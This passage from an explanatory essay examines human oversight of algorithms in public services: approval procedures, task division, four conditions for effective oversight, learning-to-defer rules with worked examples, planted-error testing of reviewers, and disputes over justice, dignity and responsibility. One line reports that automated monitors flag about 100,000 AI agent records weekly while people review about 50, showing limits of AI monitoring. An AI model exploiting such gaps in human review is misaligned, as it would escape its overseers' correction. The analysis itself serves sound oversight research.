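If people are to work with the algorithm, the agency would have to test the combination, first with members of the public in a laboratory and then with the professionals who will use it, and monitor it after the launch. The public or an elected body would approve or reject the plan. Green's model for local government is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which requires city departments to publish a report on surveillance technology and then get the council's approval for it.

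The weakness of this proposal is that people decide alone if the evidence is insufficient, and nobody has to show that they do it well. Amsterdam's tests found bias in its caseworkers as well as in its model. Many arrangements could also pass Green's test even though the algorithm would do better without the reviewer, because people with AI usually do better than people alone. An agency would need to compare people alone, the algorithm alone and the two together.

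### Waiting for a better machine, or dividing the task

Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have long known that it is hard to monitor a machine that is nearly always right. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out the irony that organisations automate a job because a computer does it better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check that the computer is working properly.

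Some researchers conclude that systems are most dangerous when they are very reliable but not reliable enough to go unchecked. Users stay alert when a tool obviously makes mistakes, and when a tool hardly ever errs, their failure to check it does little harm. These researchers would generally keep algorithmic tools out of high-stakes decisions unless the tools are significantly better than people. They would also divide decisions into parts, giving the machine only the parts it does extremely well and leaving people with real work instead of just monitoring the machine.

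New Zealand's Accident Compensation Corporation planned a system of this kind in 2018. It received about two million claims a year and accepted roughly 96% of them. The system would check that a claim was complete, identify the type of accident and estimate the probability that the claim deserved approval. It could accept a simple claim, such as one for stitches after a cut, but it could not refuse any. Staff would handle every claim it did not accept and make all of the roughly 80,000 refusals a year.

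This arrangement has people make the decisions that can hurt a claimant most, but it does not remove every source of bias. Staff who know that the system did not accept a claim may become suspicious of the claim before they open the file. Claimants with complicated injuries may also wait longer than others.

Waiting for a much better system leads to avoidable errors too. Suppose officials decide 100,000 claims a year and get 5% wrong, while an available system would get 4% wrong. An agency that waits for a system with a 2% error rate accepts 1,000 additional errors each year. The agency also has to check who would benefit, because a system can make fewer errors than people on average but more for a small group.

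### Repairing the design instead of the output

Santoro argues in *If human oversight fails, how can we build AI systems that don't?* that the most important decisions come before anyone switches a system on. If a dispatch system sends too many police officers to minority neighbourhoods, overriding its recommendations one by one does not correct the cause, which lies in the training data, the measure of risk or how the designers weighted competing goals. Santoro regards these as policy choices that require democratic accountability.

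Santoro would even build much of people's knowledge of context into the system. A white van means little by itself, but emergency workers may notice one being driven strangely in an unusual place. Santoro argues that if such cues are systematic enough to guide people, designers can include them in the model, which will apply them more consistently than people under pressure.

The American health algorithm supports the first part of this argument, since changing its target removed most of the measured disparity. But it took an outside evaluation to reveal the problem. Santoro accepts that managers must monitor results, and relies on imagined cases rather than data about how often designers anticipate faults. The second part is more doubtful. Call workers in Allegheny County could compensate for wrong scores partly because they had heard the caller, and much of what a caller conveys is never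 recorded in a database.

### Four conditions for effective oversight

All of these positions depend on what the people involved can do. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) takes the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk and sets out four conditions for a person to do this effectively. The person needs *causal power*, the ability to make a relevant difference; *epistemic access*, sufficient knowledge of the situation; *self-control*, the ability to choose any available course of action and carry it out; and *fitting intentions*, wanting what their role requires.

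Sterz and colleagues write mainly about supervising a system and treat engineering decisions as a separate task. However, Gaube and colleagues count retraining and redesign as forms of intervention, and the conditions apply well to all three stages.

| Condition | Data | Evaluation | Final decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal power | Can change the target, the labels or a person's record | Can have the system suspended or past cases reopened | Can change the outcome in practice, not only on paper |
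| Epistemic access | Knows how staff produced the data and who is missing from them | Has correct answers to compare with the outputs | Has evidence that does not depend on the system |
| Self-control | Stays careful through thousands of labels | Stays attentive through a long sample of files | Stays alert when errors are rare |
| Fitting intentions | Wants accurate data more than an early launch | Wants to find faults, even in a paying client's product | Wants the right result more than a short queue |

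A person who lacks one condition cannot make up for it with the others. Amsterdam's Participation Council understood the welfare model and wanted to protect claimants, but it could not stop the pilot. Staff in Michigan could dismiss a fraud accusation but often had only the same averaged wage figures as the computer.

The same measure can also help with one condition and harm another. Reviewers who have to justify their decisions may study each case more closely, but they may also accept a wrong output to avoid having to explain an override. Some jobs create a conflict of intentions. A recruiter who has to both hire the strongest candidates and prevent unfairness may be reluctant to invite an applicant whom the system ranks low. The organisation could make somebody else responsible for preventing unfairness.

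The conditions are easier to use as a checklist than as a measure. Sterz and colleagues deliberately do not specify how much power or knowledge is enough, because this varies by job. A weak bail judge and a good one may both appear to meet all four conditions until someone examines their decisions.

### Letting the system choose which cases to refer

If reviewers have little time, the system itself can pick the cases they see. In *learning to defer*, a program learns both to make decisions and to recognise which ones to leave to a person. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, show that the fewest errors result if the system refers a case whenever the person is at least as likely to be right about it. Let p be the probability that the system's best answer is correct, q the probability that the person's answer is correct, and c the cost of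 asking, measured in errors. The system should refer the case if:

(1 − q) + c ≤ 1 − p

The left-hand side is the expected loss if the person decides, and the right-hand side is the expected loss if the system does. In this invented example, asking an official adds a loss equal to 0.05 of an error.

| Type of claim | Expected loss if the system decides | Expected loss if the official decides, including the cost of asking | Who decides |
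|---|---|---|---|
| Regular wages | 0.03 | 0.08 + 0.05 = 0.13 | System |
| New business | 0.30 | 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.20 | Official |
| Two jobs | 0.10 | 0.07 + 0.05 = 0.12 | System |
| Unclear household | 0.45 | 0.50 + 0.05 = 0.55 | System |

The official is slightly better than the system at claims involving two jobs, but not by enough to justify the official's time. The system's predictions are least certain for claims with unclear households, but those claims stay with the system because the official does even worse on them.

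Mozannar and Sontag also argue that developers should train the system to complement the person it works with. Suppose that 600 of 1,000 claimants are self-employed and the official decides all of their claims correctly. A simple model trained to handle every claim gets 80 of the other 400 wrong (20%). A model trained to focus on those 400 might get only 20 wrong (5%). But the specialised model will do badly on self-employed people's claims if the office runs short of staff and leaves those claims to the computer.

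#### When the system misjudges itself

The rule works only if the system's estimate of its own accuracy is roughly right. Suppose the system estimates its error rate on new-business claims at 3%, when the true rate is 30%. It then refers none of these claims to an official. In 1,000 such claims, it makes 300 errors, where an official would have made 150.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found this problem in models that interpret geospatial images. On clean images, a model's confidence was a useful sign of whether it was right. As cloud, blur and other distortions increased, leaving out the 10% of predictions with the lowest confidence stopped improving accuracy, and for the most overconfident models it made accuracy worse. A system that relies on confidence to decide which cases to refer to a person may therefore fail to refer them when conditions have changed and human help is most needed. *OmniMed-Jev*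 (2026) cites evidence that, in medicine, withholding uncertain predictions can harm patients with under-represented conditions even if the system's confidence looks accurate on average.

A system trained specifically to refer cases to people will not necessarily choose those cases better. One such system in *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?* (2025) learned to refer mainly images from one class, regardless of how well it classified them.

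The system also has to estimate the person's accuracy, which can change as they gain experience or get tired. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) uses the expert's recent results to update this estimate, and its method adapted better than earlier ones. An agency could use this method only if it quickly found out whether its officials had been right.

#### People may decide differently after a referral

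Simulations of deferral usually assume that people decide referred cases as they would without AI. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* with 259 clinicians who treated simulated patients with severe breathing problems. Each clinician saw three cases without AI and then six with it. One group saw all of the AI's predictions. For the other group, the researchers replaced every wrong prediction and a few correct ones with a message that the model deferred to the clinician.

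For the conditions that the AI tended to get wrong, clinicians chose the right treatment 62% of the time without AI and 50% of the time when they saw its predictions. Hiding the predictions recovered part of the lost accuracy. But clinicians who saw the message left more conditions untreated than they had without AI, perhaps because they took the lack of a prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong. In this illness, a missed treatment may be more harmful than an unnecessary one.

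The researchers used the true diagnoses to decide what to hide, so this system detected its own errors far better than a real one could, but the side effect still appeared. The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness or practice may have affected the comparison with them, but the order cannot explain the difference between the two groups that used AI.

#### Keeping some reviews outside the system's control

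An agency can limit the damage from bad referrals by also reviewing cases that the system did not pick. In the simulation of American food benefits, *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* varied the share of detectable errors that the AI flagged. When staff reviewed only flagged cases, 17 jurisdictions met the study's target if the AI flagged 60% of these errors, and 21 did if it flagged all of them. Adding ordinary reviews to the 60% version raised the number from 17 to 25, because the AI could not detect some kinds of error however well it worked.

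Referral also requires people with time to review the cases. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from Anthropic, whose automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of agents' work a week, of which people review about 50.

### Planting errors to test reviewers

An organisation can find out whether its reviewers are paying attention by mixing known errors into their work. Airport security does this with Threat Image Projection, which inserts fictional weapons and other threats into X-ray images of luggage at unpredictable moments. Screeners learn immediately whether they spotted one. The EDPS recommends the method to keep reviewers alert.

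The results can also help estimate how many real errors get through. If a reviewer catches 60% of the planted errors and 300 real ones, there were probably about 500 real errors, of which 200 went unnoticed. With only 50 planted errors, the true catch rate could easily be 14 percentage points higher or lower.

The estimate assumes that planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, including some ratings the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The experts caught 55% of the planted errors that were four points off but only 29% of those that were two points off. An agency that planted only obvious errors would therefore overestimate how well its reviewers catch real ones. The experts also objected to 10% of the correct ratings, which planted errors alone would not have revealed. They seldom revised their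 own ratings, even when they recognised that the AI's ratings were wrong.

Planted errors can also change how people treat genuine cases. The reviewer in the earlier example chooses the best threshold for overriding a system that errs in 1% of cases. Among 10,000 outputs, this reviewer catches about 10 of the 100 errors and wrongly overrides about five correct outputs, leaving 95 errors. If the agency adds 400 planted errors, almost 5% of what the reviewer sees is wrong. A reviewer who adjusts to this becomes more suspicious and catches 31 of the real errors, but wrongly overrides about 63 correct outputs. That leaves 132 errors in the genuine cases, more than the 100 the system makes alone.

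In this example, planting errors is worthwhile only if missing an error is at least 2.7 times as harmful as spoiling a correct output. This is clearly true for a bomb in a suitcase, where a false alarm wastes a few minutes, but less clear for benefit claims. The agency would also have to remove every planted case before it led to a letter or a payment.

### Disagreements about facts and about values

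Better evidence could settle some of these disputes. An agency can test whether its reviewers meet the break-even condition, whether its system's uncertainty estimates are accurate, and how many faults its designers foresaw. The results will differ between workplaces, so the EDPS could be right about some and Green about others. Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same figures.

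#### Individual justice

Officials who apply general policies to particular people should treat everyone alike, which requires rules, but also respond to each person's situation, which requires discretion. The political scientist Michael Lipsky called this an essential paradox. For example, a benefit rule might excuse claimants who miss an appointment for a "good reason". The agency can list illness and funerals, but no list will cover every good reason. According to Reuben Binns, whom Green cites, individual justice requires human judgment where a decision involves ethical and contextual analysis.

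This is a stronger argument for control over the final decision than the hope that reviewers will catch errors, because it would apply even if the system predicted officials' usual decisions perfectly. It conflicts with Santoro's proposal to build people's knowledge of context into the model. Part of the conflict is factual, since researchers could study how much of officials' judgment follows a pattern. The rest is about whether a claimant is entitled to have a person consider a reason nobody has given before.

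The argument does not require a person to check every output. Adding up wages takes no ethical judgment, and Green also cites Aziz Huq's view that a general right to a human decision may be inadvisable. Discretion also has drawbacks, because two officials may treat the same excuse differently, and one may be prejudiced. Learning to defer cannot determine how much discretion to allow, because it measures only departures from a known right answer. An agency that values individual justice could instead require that a person always decide certain questions, even if this increases measured errors.

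#### Dignity

Some people find it dehumanising to have an algorithm judge them. Researchers can measure how common this feeling is, but the measurement cannot show how much accuracy a society should give up to respect it. If human hearings led to two more wrong decisions in every 100, some people would still want a hearing and others would not. An agency might let claimants choose, although those who chose the algorithm could not know whether it would get their case wrong.

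#### Responsibility

Sterz and colleagues argue that a person with causal power, sufficient knowledge and self-control is morally responsible for reducing the risk. An organisation that puts a powerless reviewer at the end of a process therefore does not make that person responsible, even if the job description assigns them responsibility. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment on overseeing a drone in which participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker link between their actions and a crash than participants who had one. This suggests that people notice when their control is not real, although their feelings do not prove who was responsible.

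On this account, several people can share responsibility, including the manager who deployed the system. Green would place more of it on agency leaders and suppliers. Those who want a named official to answer for each decision may prefer human control over the final decision, even if work on the data would prevent more errors.

Green also points out that perfect oversight cannot justify a system with an unjust purpose. Many opponents of police facial recognition object to the surveillance itself and would object at least as much if every match were correct.
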